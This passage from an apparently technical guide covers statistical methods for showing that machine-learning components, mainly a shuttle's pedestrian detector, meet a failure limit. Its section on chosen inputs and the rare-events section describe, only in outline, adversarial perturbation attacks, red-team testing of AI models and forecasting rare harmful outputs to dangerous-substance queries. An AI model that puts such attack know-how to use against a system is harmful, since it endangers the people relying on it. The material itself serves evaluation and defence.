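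The engineers can't estimate ρ from a failure-free test, because every result is the same, so it is safer to count encounters instead of images. At 30 images per encounter, 100,000 images make 3,333 encounters, and the bound is 9 × 10^-4, hardly worse than before. This bound is valid however strongly the images depend on each other, because the chance that an encounter has no failures is at most 1 − p, the chance that an image picked from it at random is correct. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) likewise advises using the number of independent units as the sample size. Farooq et al. (2026) follow this practice in *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* by comparing whole recordings.

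The shuttle's limit already applies to encounters, but encounters can also depend on each other. For example, a dirty lens may affect every encounter that day. At 24 encounters a day, a correlation of 0.1 between encounters on the same day makes 29,956 encounters equivalent to about 9,100 independent ones, and the bound rises from 10^-4 to 3.3 × 10^-4. Spreading the test over more days and more buses reduces this effect. Salako and Zhao's Bayesian models can include any remaining doubt about independence in the calculation.

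### Keeping the test set unseen

Engineers can test each new version of the detector on recordings of old encounters. This helps development but makes the recordings less and less useful as evidence, because the team keeps whichever version happens to do well on them.

Suppose a team has ten candidate detectors, all exactly at the limit. Each has a 5% chance of passing the failure-free test. If their failures are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of candidates, k, which raises the number of failure-free demands required to ln(k/0.05)/p. For the shuttle, that is about 53,000 demands for ten candidates and 76,000 for a hundred. The catalogue recommends the same correction when a developer tests several requirements on one dataset.

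The correction works if the team chooses its candidates without looking at the test results. It also works if the team develops the candidates one after another, learns only that each one failed, and stops at the first pass, because the series of candidates is then the same as if the team had planned it in advance. But once the developers see which pedestrians the detector missed, they can train it on those pedestrians, and dividing by k is no longer enough to support the claim.

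The simplest safeguard is a sealed test set. Somebody outside the development team keeps the recordings, the team freezes the detector and the pass criterion, and the test runs once. The developers may have the recordings afterwards, but the next version needs new ones. For a town with a single shuttle, that would mean another three years of driving. *STAR* (2019) describes a way to make such rules auditable. Each test on a dataset produces a signed certificate that records its result and its place in the sequence, so an auditor can check that the correction accounts for every test in the log. The log can't reveal tests on a private copy of the data, so access to the recordings must be controlled as well.

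Test data can also overlap with training data by accident. TÜV AUSTRIA's auditors have found images from the same video in both. Schweighofer and colleagues also describe a well-known network for detecting pneumonia, whose developers randomly divided 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients into training and test sets. Some patients had X-rays in both sets, and the network could recognise them. When the developers later separated the data by patient, performance fell.

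How to divide the data into training and test sets depends on the claim. The hospital's future patients will be new to the network, so the test patients should be new too. The shuttle will keep encountering the same commuters, so its test data should include them, but recorded on later days than the training data. A claim about a second town would need test data with people and streets that are not in the training data.

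### Who decides what was correct

The requirement "detect a pedestrian in the road" is too vague to determine whether a detector has failed. Burton points out that the requirement must define who counts as a pedestrian, the distance and degree of occlusion at which the system must detect them, and how many misses in a row are tolerable. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes a similar point about testing AI models for harmful outputs. A stricter judge finds a higher failure rate in the same model, so a failure rate means little without the scoring rule used.

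When a test allows no failures, a single verdict can decide the outcome. If the detector misses someone stepping out from behind a bus shelter, a team under pressure may conclude that the bus didn't need to brake and pass the test. The team should write down the scoring rule before the test, and the people who settle disputed cases should not know what the detector reported. They should also have evidence besides the camera's images, such as laser scans or roadside video, so that they don't overlook the same people as the detector. If the team knows how often the labels are wrong, it can correct the bound for those errors.

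Engineers should also check the test harness by running some encounters both live and in replay and comparing the outputs, because replay software may compress the video, drop images or deliver them at the wrong speed. The safety case should express any remaining doubt as a number. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) shows one way to do this for a network that detects cones. The network found 2,334 cones and missed 106. With so many examples, the calculation left almost no statistical uncertainty, but the researchers knew too little about the quality of the dataset, so they added some uncertainty by hand. The amount is a matter of judgement, but a reviewer can see the figure and challenge it.

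### Differences between the test and real use

Even a perfect random sample represents only the conditions at the time and place of sampling. TÜV AUSTRIA's auditors report, among other typical mistakes, that some developers trained and tested systems only on data from Germany, Austria and Switzerland but meant to sell them across Europe. Others imitated certain operating conditions with image filters instead of recording them, so the real conditions appeared in neither the training data nor the test data. Test results from such data can be excellent even if performance then drops in the field.

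Suppose use differs from the test only in how often each situation occurs, and no situation is more than r times as common in use as in the test. Each situation then contributes at most r times as much to the pfd, so the pfd in use is at most r times the pfd in the test. If the shuttle's engineers think some conditions could be twice as common in use as in their sample, they can test to a limit of 5 × 10^-5 instead of 10^-4, which takes twice as many demands. This doesn't work for a condition that is absent from the test, because r is then infinite.

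The rule also fails if the detector responds differently to the same situation, for example because the camera is 20 centimetres higher on the production bus than on the test bus. The team can check for this by running the detector on the production bus while a human drives and comparing its misses with those in the test. The same comparison is useful after release, as streets, clothing and vehicles change.

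### Inputs that somebody chooses

The operational profile covers situations that arise by chance, not ones that an attacker chooses. Suppose a printed pattern on a coat makes the detector overlook the wearer. If the pattern turns up by chance once in 10^12 demands, it has no practical effect on the pfd and random testing is very unlikely to find it, but the detector will still fail whenever an attacker wears the coat.

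Attackers can also search for errors deliberately instead of relying on chance. A common method starts with an ordinary image and searches for the small change that increases the network's error most, often changing each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range. Wiesbrock observes that research on such attacks suggests attackers can always find an image that a network gets wrong.

Testers can measure how well a system resists a particular attack. Kaur considers an attack that succeeds 90% of the time against a weak system and 10% of the time against a strong one, so a single failed attempt is nine times as likely if the system is strong. Testers using a fixed set of prompts to distinguish a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 from half that rate would need about 4,400 prompts without a harmful output to get equally strong evidence. An attack that succeeds 90% of the time against both systems provides no evidence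 about which one the testers have.

These figures apply only to the attack tested, and a better one may appear later. The shuttle's safety case should therefore limit its claim of 10^-4 to situations that arise without hostile intent, and cover deliberate attacks in a separate security argument.

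## Estimating failures too rare to see in ordinary testing

Suppose the shuttle's laser scanner catches only 90% of the pedestrians that the detector misses, so that the detector's limit is 10^-5. One shuttle would need 34 years of direct testing to support this limit. Engineers who can't wait that long can divide the possible inputs into small regions and test each one intensively, simulate dangerous situations far more often than they really occur, or extrapolate from near misses. Each approach needs an assumption that direct testing doesn't, and engineers have to justify that assumption in the safety case.

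### Adding up small regions

Dong and colleagues propose a reliability assessment model for classifiers. It uses the same weighted average as the test with low sun, but with very small strata:

p = Σ w_i λ_i

Here w_i is the probability that a random demand falls in region i, and λ_i is the probability that the classifier mislabels a demand in that region. A toy problem from Siemens Mobility, in which a network sorts points on a square into two classes, demonstrates the model.

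1. They estimate from the data how close together two points with different correct labels can lie, and make the regions slightly smaller than that. Every point in a region should then have the same correct label. This gives 250 × 250, or 62,500, regions.
2. They smooth the collected points into a continuous density, which gives a weight w_i even for regions without any data.
3. They draw random points in each region and count the wrong labels. A region with data takes its correct label from the data, and an empty region takes whichever label the classifier itself gives most often. A region whose data points have different labels counts as failing always.
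4. They add up the weighted results, combine the variances and calculate an upper bound.

The third step needs no new human labels, so a team can run thousands of tests per region and pay only for computing. The results on three artificial datasets are less reassuring.

| Dataset | Error on separate test data | Estimated failure probability | Reported 97.5% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens example | 1.80% | 0.489% | 0.490% |
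| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.829% | 0.832% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.525% | 0.525% |

In all three cases the upper bound is below the error on the test data, and for the sparse data it is almost ten times lower. Dong and colleagues attribute the low estimates to the networks' robustness, since small changes to a point rarely changed the label. The rule for empty regions probably also lowers the estimates. If the classifier is wrong throughout an empty region, its own wrong predictions determine the region's label, so the region counts as free of errors. Dong and colleagues concede that the rule is a strong assumption if the classifier does very badly in some regions.

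The bounds are also suspiciously tight. They match the published formula only if the variance column contains standard deviations. If it contains variances, the first bound should be about 0.88%, which is still only half the test error.

The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of input values. A third coordinate would raise it from 62,500 to 15.6 million. Each image from the underwater robot's camera has 196,608 values. Dong and colleagues therefore train a second network to compress each image to eight numbers and estimate the operational profile in this smaller space. They then turn a sample of the compressed points back into images and test small random changes to each one.

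This makes the calculation feasible but limits it to images close to those already collected. It also ignores error in the estimated profile and in the failure rates of individual regions. For a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, training on deliberately altered images raised the test error from 8.5% to 16.3% but lowered the estimated failure probability. For the shuttle, such a model could show how well the detector handles noise in familiar images, but not a costume that appears in no recording.

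### Making dangerous situations common

Simulation lets engineers choose which situations to test. Let P(x) be the probability of situation x in real use, and let F(x) be 1 if the detector fails in that situation and 0 if it doesn't. Engineers can pick another distribution, Q, in which dangerous situations are common, and rewrite the pfd without changing its value:

p = Σ P(x) F(x) = Σ Q(x) × [P(x)/Q(x)] × F(x)

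The right-hand side is an average over situations drawn from Q, in which each failure has weight P(x)/Q(x) instead of 1. Statisticians call this importance sampling and call Q the proposal distribution. As in a stratified test, the weights correct for the altered mix of situations. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) calls this a bias correction.

Suppose one demand in 10,000 involves a person stepping out between parked cars in low sun, and the detector misses 5% of these people. Such demands contribute 10^-4 × 0.05 = 5 × 10^-6 to the probability of failure on demand. An ordinary sample of 10,000 demands would contain about one of them and probably no failure. The engineers instead simulate 10,000 demands, half of them of this kind, and give each of that half a weight of 10^-4/0.5 = 2 × 10^-4. About 250 of these 5,000 demands fail, so the estimated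 contribution is 250 × 2 × 10^-4 / 10,000 = 5 × 10^-6, with a standard error of about 6%. An ordinary sample would need about 51 million demands to be as precise.

### How a poor proposal hides failures

Suppose the detector also misses everyone who is pulling a large suitcase, and that these people make up two demands in 100,000. The true pfd is then 2.5 × 10^-5, which is over the limit. The engineers did not think of suitcases, so these demands appear only in the ordinary half of the simulation, and a test of 10,000 simulated demands contains an average of 0.1 of them. The test includes none about nine times in ten, and the engineers then report 5 × 10^-6, a fifth of the true value, still with a standard error of 6%. If one does appear, that failure has a weight of 2 and raises the estimate to about 2 × 10^-4. The estimates would average to the true value over many repetitions of the test,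 but the engineers run it only once.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula that separates the two sources of error:

variance / p² = [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r] / N

N is the number of simulated demands and r is the share of them that fail. χ² measures how unevenly the proposal amplifies the different ways of failing, and is zero if it amplifies them all by the same factor. Without the suitcases, r is 0.025 and χ² is zero, which gives the 6% error. With them, the true standard error is about 250% of the pfd, but the engineers can't see this unless a suitcase appears in the sample. Yang and colleagues therefore warn that engineers cannot use the weights in a sample to certify that the proposal covers ways of failing that never appeared in that sample.

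*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) points to inequalities, such as Hoeffding's, that hold for weighted samples whatever their distribution. But the guarantees they give are weak here. With weights of up to 2 and 10,000 demands, Hoeffding's inequality adds 0.024 to the estimate, over 2,000 times the shuttle's limit.

For failure types that nobody thought of, the bound comes only from the ordinary half of the test. If 5,000 ordinary demands contain no such failure, the bound is 6 × 10^-4, or 60 times the limit. A team with a fast simulator should therefore also run 300,000 ordinary demands, which take three and a half days at one second each.

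### Accelerated driving tests

In a well-known 2023 *Nature* paper, Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and others applied importance sampling to driving. They used reinforcement learning to teach simulated vehicles when to make a dangerous manoeuvre. Liu's group has since proposed an independent test for automated vehicles based on this idea.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the simulation chooses which vehicle to make more dangerous. At each moment, for every nearby vehicle, it multiplies how often human drivers make each possible manoeuvre by how likely that manoeuvre is to cause a crash, then adds up the results. The vehicle with the highest total becomes the challenger. The simulation makes the challenger's dangerous manoeuvres more likely, while the other vehicles drive normally. The weight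 of a lap is the product of the ratios P/Q at every step.

The simulation has to estimate the chance of a crash before the tested vehicle's reactions are known, so it bases the estimate on a model of a human driver. This may create a blind spot, because the simulation will give little emphasis to manoeuvres that are easy for people but hard for the automated vehicle.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, used accelerated simulation to test Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. About 3,500 laps of a simulated town took 936 hours on several cloud servers. The estimated crash rate was 3.01 × 10^-3 per mile, about 1,000 times the human rate of 3.00 × 10^-6. They put the speed-up only at "orders of magnitude", and Autoware was too unsafe to show what the method can do, because ordinary simulation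 would produce a crash about every 330 miles. The acceleration would really matter only for a vehicle as safe as a human driver, which would crash about every 330,000 miles.

The test revealed faults that nobody was looking for. At one small roundabout, Autoware replanned its path around a vehicle that had slightly encroached on its lane, and then got stuck. The developers fixed the fault. Similarly, *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports failures of a commercial self-driving truck system in a scenario where ordinary random simulation found none.

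### A measured speed-up

Researchers can check the arithmetic better with language models because they can calculate the true probability of some rare outputs very precisely. A language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Yang and colleagues adjusted a copy of a model until it often produced a chosen rare token. They then sampled texts from the copy and weighted each by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy.

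One experiment used tokens that the small model GPT-2 would produce in only one out of every 10 to 100 million ten-token texts. For 95% of the estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true probability, ordinary sampling needed about 87 million texts and importance sampling needed about 349. Including the computing needed to adjust the copy of GPT-2 used for importance sampling, the method reduced total computing about 1,750-fold for ten-token texts and about 950-fold for 50-token texts.

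The method is inefficient for common events. For one that occurred in about one text in 400, it used about 60 times as much computing as ordinary sampling. It also helped less when the event could happen in several ways. When three tokens all had to appear, in any order, it reduced computing by at most a factor of 11. The copy also needed a large enough penalty for departing from the original model. Otherwise it produced the token in only a few ways, and the estimates were far too low.

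The experiments used small models and harmless events, so they provide little evidence of how well the method would estimate the rate of serious failures, such as an AI agent deleting a database. Because the estimates are accurate only to within a factor of ten, an estimate should be at least ten times below the limit before anyone relies on it.

### Reaching a failure in steps

Splitting methods need a score for how close each simulated demand came to failure, but they don't require the team to choose a proposal in advance. For the shuttle, the score could be the time left to brake when the detector reports the person.

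The engineers simulate 1,000 demands from the operational profile and keep the 100 with the least time left. They make small random changes to these to produce 1,000 new demands, each at least as dangerous as the mildest of the 100. They accept changes at rates that preserve the proportions of real use. Then they keep the worst 100 again. Each round reaches situations ten times rarer, so if the time left falls to zero after five rounds, the failure probability is 0.1^5, or 10^-5. This takes about 5,000 demands plus the rejected changes, whereas an ordinary sample would need ten million to contain 100 failures.

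Dong and colleagues use splitting to find rare errors within their small regions. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of how companies test automated driving, reports that practitioners already use similar techniques and see scenarios with many variables as a key limitation.

Splitting also assumes that failures come with warning signs. The suitcase failure doesn't fit this assumption if the detector reports everyone else in good time, because no series of slightly worse encounters leads to it. Yang and colleagues had a comparable problem with another method that explores through small random changes. With 1.38 times the computing budget of their own method, it produced none of the events rarer than about 10^-5.

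### How simulator error enters the bound

So far the simulator has been assumed to be right. Let p_sim be the failure probability in simulation, and let d be the probability that a random real demand causes a failure that the simulator would have shown as a success. Every real failure either also happens in the simulator or is one of these disagreements, so

p_real ≤ p_sim + d

The engineers can estimate d by recreating real encounters in the simulator and comparing the results. In the example without suitcases, p_sim is 5 × 10^-6, which leaves 5 × 10^-6 for d. To show with 95% confidence that d is no higher than this, they need 600,000 real encounters without a disagreement. A direct test of the detector would need only half as many, so random comparisons alone cannot justify the simulator at these rates.

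Comparisons are much more informative if they concentrate on situations where failures are common. Suppose the engineers stage 300 encounters in low sun on a test track, with a dummy stepping out between parked cars, and the detector misses 18. The miss rate is 6%, close to the simulator's 5%, with an upper bound of 8.8% at 95% confidence. Since these situations make up one demand in 10,000, they contribute at most 8.8 × 10^-6 to the probability of failure per demand, which is just within the limit. The argument still depends on the detector responding to the dummy as it would to a person, and on the figure of one in 10,000. The bound also leaves hardly any room for failures in other situations.

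Liu and colleagues checked their simulated traffic against real crash statistics. Simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 × 10^-6 times per mile, compared with 3.00 × 10^-6 in Michigan. The close agreement is partly a result of their method, which adjusts the simulated drivers' error rates until the mix of crashes matches real data. The comparison also concerns crashes between human drivers, who may behave differently around an automated vehicle. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) lists biases in the behaviour, movement and frequency of events as limitations of existing crash simulations.

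More importantly for the shuttle, Liu and colleagues bypassed Autoware's perception and gave the driving software the true positions of all objects. Their crash rate therefore excludes crashes caused by failures to detect objects. They name sensor data and human behaviour as the two main gaps between simulation and reality.

### Extrapolating from the tail

Near misses are more common than failures, so engineers can also study how quickly near misses become rarer as the margin shrinks. Suppose that in 30,000 real encounters the bus had less than 0.6 seconds to spare 300 times, less than 0.4 seconds 30 times and less than 0.2 seconds three times. Each 0.2-second reduction makes the event ten times rarer. If the pattern continues for one more step, the bus will run out of time in one encounter in 100,000.

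Extreme value theory gives such extrapolations a mathematical basis. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many random values follow one of three families of distributions, so one can predict even larger values from a few large observations. This assumes that the data reach far enough into the tail and that the same mechanism produces the values beyond them. The prediction can fail if, for example, the detector never reports people with suitcases, because they may then cause no near misses before the first accident.

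Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tested this kind of forecast on a larger scale. A developer may test a language model on a thousand queries before users send it billions. Even if no test produces a harmful answer, each query has some small probability of producing one, and the riskiest queries matter most. Jones and colleagues took the ten riskiest queries in a test and fitted a straight line to

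log(1/n) = aψ + b, with ψ = −ln(−ln q)

where q is the probability of a harmful answer that only one query in n reaches or exceeds. Suppose q is 10^-6 for one query in 100 and 10^-4 for one in 1,000. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, and the line implies that it shrinks by the same factor, two thirds, with every further tenfold increase in n. For one query in 10,000 it is 2.67, so q is 0.2%. For one in 100,000 it is 1.78, and q is 1.7%.

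Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries about making dangerous chemical and biological substances to forecast the risk of the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. Of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of only the riskiest ones.

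Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a revealing keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time.

This is useful as an early warning, but the forecasts were too low a third of the time, so they can't be used as 95% upper bounds. The researchers didn't attach uncertainty estimates to their forecasts. They extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, and always to queries from the same source as the test. Real attackers, however, change their queries when the first ones fail.

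### What a reviewer can accept

| Method | Added assumption | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Small regions | Collected data reach every important region, and the labels are right | A failure rate close to known inputs |
| Importance sampling | The simulator is accurate, and the proposal covers every important way of failing | A very low rate for failure types the team has anticipated |
| Splitting | The simulator is accurate, and failures develop gradually | A very low rate for failures that near misses lead up to |
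| Tail extrapolation | The tail keeps its shape beyond the data | A rough forecast that shows where to test more |

Importance sampling can support the strongest claim if track tests back up the simulator, but only for the failure types the simulator includes. A reviewer should look for failure types that were left out. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) notes that users generally choose the variables in simulated scenarios themselves, without drawing directly on crash records. The reviewer can take accident reports that the developers haven't used and ask how often the simulation would generate each accident. The estimated failure rate leaves out any accident that the simulation would never generate.

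Testing the same system in a different way can also reveal failures that an estimated crash rate leaves out. The traffic model that Liu and colleagues used for their crash rate describes only the actions of other vehicles. They also ran separate scripted scenarios. In one, a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk, and Autoware hit the pedestrian in 79% of runs.

If no such second test exists, the reviewer can plant a fault. Someone outside the team alters a copy of the detector so that it ignores people with suitcases, and the team applies its method to this copy without knowing what has changed. If the estimated pfd stays at 5 × 10^-6, the method cannot detect failures of this kind, and the team cannot claim a lower rate for them in the safety case than ordinary random testing supports.

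## Generalisation bounds and conformal prediction

Developers may also offer a reviewer guarantees from learning theory, the mathematics of how well a model trained on a sample will do on new cases. A generalisation bound limits how much a network's error in use can exceed its error on its training data. Conformal prediction replaces the network's single answer with a set of answers that contains the correct one with a stated probability. Both depend on the same sampling conditions as the shuttle's test, and people easily mistake them for stronger guarantees.

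### Bounds from training data

A network's error rate on its training data is usually too low, because training fitted the weights to those very examples. The generalisation gap G is the average error in use minus the average error on the training data. In its guidance on machine learning, EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, writes a generalisation bound as

P(G < ε) > 1 − δ

Here ε is the tolerated gap and δ is the tolerated chance of exceeding it. The probability is taken over possible training sets of the same size. If many teams each collected such a training set and trained a network in the same way, at most about a fraction δ of them would have a gap of ε or more. The bound applies to an average over all inputs, so it doesn't limit the error rate in fog.

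A flexible model can memorise its examples, so bounds computed from training data include a penalty for flexibility. One classic measure is the VC dimension d, the largest number of examples that a family of models can label in every possible way. With N training examples, EASA gives the bound as

G < √[(d ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

For a network with seven million weights, seven million is a fairly low estimate of d. With ten million training images, the bound on the gap is then 0.86, and the gap cannot exceed 1 in any case. Reducing the bound to 0.01 would take about 870 billion images.

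PAC-Bayes bounds are tighter (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). The team chooses a probability distribution over networks before seeing the data, and training turns it into another. Learning theorists call these the prior and posterior, though here they describe network weights and not beliefs about a failure rate. The penalty grows with the distance between the two distributions. Suppose a share s of the prior falls on networks that do well on the n training examples, and training concentrates on those. With the best choice of settings, one common bound then adds

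√[(ln(1/s) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)]

to the training error. Hardly any network with random weights recognises pedestrians. If one in 10^1000 does, 100,000 examples give a penalty of 0.11 at 95% confidence, about a thousand times the shuttle's limit.

In *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?*, Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025) prove that for most PAC-Bayes bounds, the best obtainable guarantee depends only on how well the networks in the prior do on the data. Researchers therefore get their tightest results by training the prior on part of the data. Picard-Weibel and colleagues call this "an unduly complex way to get test bounds", because the guarantee is close to what researchers would get by training only on that part and testing on the rest.

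Their own example shows how much looser a PAC-Bayes bound can be than one from an ordinary test. One of two classifiers makes no errors on 500 cases, and the other is wrong half the time. The PAC-Bayes bound on the error rate is 0.062 at 95% confidence. An ordinary test that treats the two classifiers as candidates and applies the Bonferroni correction gives a bound of 0.0074.

Training-data bounds should be most useful when data are so scarce that holding some back harms the model. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021) tested this case on artificial problems and found that the exact binomial bound from held-out data was still tighter. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) likewise describes the best bounds for neural networks as significantly weaker than estimates from held-out data. A PAC-Bayes bound also usually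 applies to a network drawn at random from the posterior, whereas the bus uses one fixed network.

### Bounds from held-out data

If the team freezes the network and counts its errors on n cases that played no part in training, the number of weights no longer matters. Hoeffding's inequality then gives, with confidence 1 − δ,

error rate in use ≤ observed error rate + √[ln(1/δ) / (2n)]

With 100,000 cases and a confidence of 0.9999, the added term is √(9.21/200,000), or 0.0068. The exact binomial bound for a test without failures is 1 − 0.0001^(1/100,000), or about 0.00009, over 70 times smaller.

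| Failures in 100,000 cases | Observed error rate | Hoeffding bound | Exact binomial bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0068 | 0.00009 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 0.0069 | 0.00028 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.0168 | 0.0112 |
| 50,000 | 0.5 | 0.5068 | 0.5059 |

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any true error rate, so it allows for the widest possible scatter, which occurs at an error rate of one half. Counts of rare failures scatter much less. To support the shuttle's limit of 10^-4 at 95% confidence, the inequality would require 150 million failure-free demands, instead of the 29,956 required by the binomial formula. Using Hoeffding's inequality in a safety case is safe but wastes most of the evidence. It is more useful for errors that vary in degree, such as the share of a person's outline that the detector misses, because the binomial formula covers only success and failure.

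### What the European aviation projects found

EASA's guidance also favours held-out data for now. It draws on a 2020 report that the agency wrote with Daedalean, a Swiss company developing flight software that uses neural networks. They found that bounds for large models are often too loose unless the training set is unreasonably large. EASA does not rule out sharper bounds in future, but for now it suggests using bounds from the testing phase, which require a large test set.

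Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, report on a second project with Daedalean, about a network that detects other aircraft. They warn against uncontrolled reuse of a test set and stress that engineers can lose the guarantee when moving the network to the aircraft's computer. If the engineers round the network's weights to save memory, for example, the bound applies to the original network and not to the one on the aircraft. The simplest remedy is to run the test on the version that will go into service.

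The MLEAP project tested the training-data bounds on real aviation software. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis ran the project from 2022 to 2024, and EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) gives the results. The consortium selected 13 bounds and first tested them on six networks that sort pictures of clothing into ten types, though it could calculate only some of the bounds. It measured error with a loss that is 0 for perfect predictions and 2.3 for a network that gives every type the same probability. The gap between training and test loss was at most 0.4, but the calculated bounds on that gap ranged from 1.2 to 147.

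Using a smaller network, with 424,810 weights, reduced one bound from 14.4 to 0.8 but also lowered accuracy from 91% to 89%. With a training loss of about 0.2, this bound guaranteed an average loss in use below 1. A loss of 1 corresponds to giving the right type a probability of only 37%.

The consortium then calculated four of the bounds for three aviation systems.

| System | Weights | Bounds on the gap after training |
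|---|---|---|
| Collision-avoidance advisories (ACAS Xu) | about 13,000 | 0.008 to 0.1 |
| Detection of dents in aircraft | 7 million | 15 to 4,642 |
| Transcription of air traffic control speech | 310 million | 7 to 16,425 |

The consortium estimated that tight bounds would require more than a billion training examples. A check against test data confirms that the bounds for the two larger systems are correct, since the actual generalisation gap is far below them, but they don't rule out anything that a safety case needs to rule out.

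Even the tight bounds for ACAS Xu do not guarantee a low rate of wrong advisories. Its networks estimate a cost for each possible turn advisory, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest estimate. The bounds limit the average error in these estimates, but two costs may differ by only 1%, so the consortium warns that an error above 0.2% on each could change the advisory.

The consortium also dismissed a bound based on held-out data because the formula includes the number of candidate networks, which they considered practically infinite. That seems too pessimistic, since a team that has frozen one network has only one candidate, and a team choosing among ten fixed networks needs only a modest correction. In the executive summary of the *MLEAP Final report*, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues call the bounds for deep networks "inconclusive" and suggest supplementing them with other analyses,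 including conformal prediction.

### How conformal prediction works

Conformal prediction works with any trained model, without retraining. Suppose the shuttle's software estimates how far a person is standing to the side of the shuttle's path.

1. The team freezes the model and collects n calibration cases, which it has not used in training, with the true distances.
2. It chooses a score that is high when an answer fits the model's output badly. Here the score is the absolute error in metres.
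3. It sorts the n scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position k, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. Call this score q.
4. For each new case, the software outputs every answer whose score would be at most q. Here that is the estimate plus or minus q.

With 1,000 calibration cases and α = 0.01, k is 991, so q is the tenth-largest error. If that error is 0.8 metres, the software reports a person estimated at 1.5 metres as standing between 0.7 and 2.3 metres from the path. The guarantee is

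P(the set contains the true answer) ≥ 1 − α

The conformal guarantee rests on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally likely. The new case's score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,001 positions, and in at least 991 of them it is no higher than q. Independent demands from the same operational profile are exchangeable, but calibration cases from summer and new cases from winter are not. The guarantee holds however inaccurate the model is, because large errors in calibration make q larger.

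### What the average hides

The 99% is an average over all the calibration sets the team might have drawn, but the team has only one. With a continuous score, the coverage from a given calibration set follows a beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. Here its mean is 99.0% and its standard deviation is about 0.3 percentage points. About 46% of calibration sets give coverage below 99%, and one in 20 gives less than about 98.4%.

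A team that wants 95% confidence in its own coverage can use the fifth-largest error instead of the tenth-largest. This follows from the binomial calculation for tests with failures, so conformal prediction doesn't reduce the amount of data needed. To cover 99.99% of demands with 95% confidence, even a team that uses the largest error needs 29,956 calibration cases, the same number as the shuttle's failure-free test.

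The 99% is also an average over inputs. *Multi-Agent Reachability Calibration with Conformal Prediction* (2023) notes that the method cannot give intervals that hold for a particular input. In the earlier example, low sun affected 1% of the shuttle's demands, so the sets could be wrong every time in low sun and still cover 99% of demands. Likewise, if only 1% of images show a pedestrian, software that reports no pedestrian in every image has 99% coverage.

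Calibrating each group separately solves this for groups the team can name. With α = 0.01, each group needs at least 99 calibration cases, and the team would need to sample about 9,900 random demands to get that many in low sun. Situations nobody thought of stay inside a larger group, where the average can hide poor coverage.

### Controlling a chosen loss

Often the question isn't whether the set contains the truth but how much harm an error does. Conformal risk control limits the average of any loss between 0 and 1 that can only fall as the team makes the output more cautious. An example is the share of a person's outline that lies outside the box the detector draws, which can only fall as the margin around the box grows. The team picks the smallest margin for which

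(n × average loss on the calibration cases + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The expected loss on a new case is then at most α. With 1,000 cases and α = 0.01, the average calibration loss can be at most 0.00901. However, a 1% average loss could mean that every box cuts off 1% of a person, or that the detector misses one person in 100 completely. The team has to choose a loss that distinguishes these cases, for example by counting any box that cuts off more than a tenth of a person as a failure. As with ordinary conformal prediction, the limit holds on average over calibration sets.

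"Learn then Test" limits risk with high probability for the team's own calibration set, even when the loss doesn't fall steadily as settings become more cautious. The team lists possible settings, such as ten detection thresholds. For each one, it tests the hypothesis that the true risk exceeds α. It keeps only the settings for which it can reject this hypothesis after correcting for multiple tests. With probability at least 1 − δ, every setting it keeps has a true risk of at most α.

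Suppose α is 1%, δ is 5% and the team has 1,000 independent calibration cases. With a Bonferroni correction for ten thresholds, a threshold passes if it causes at most two failures. If the team instead fixes the order in advance, starts with the most cautious threshold and stops at the first that doesn't pass, it needs no correction and can allow up to four failures per threshold. This guarantee has the same form as a classical confidence level, so it fits more easily into a safety case than one that holds only on average over calibration sets.

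### Runways and railway signals

Railway researchers applied these methods early. In *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals*, Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023) enlarged the boxes that a detector drew around signals until the boxes met a chosen probability of success. They used an exploratory set of images taken from the driver's position and described the work as a first step. *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (2023) also covers railway signalling.

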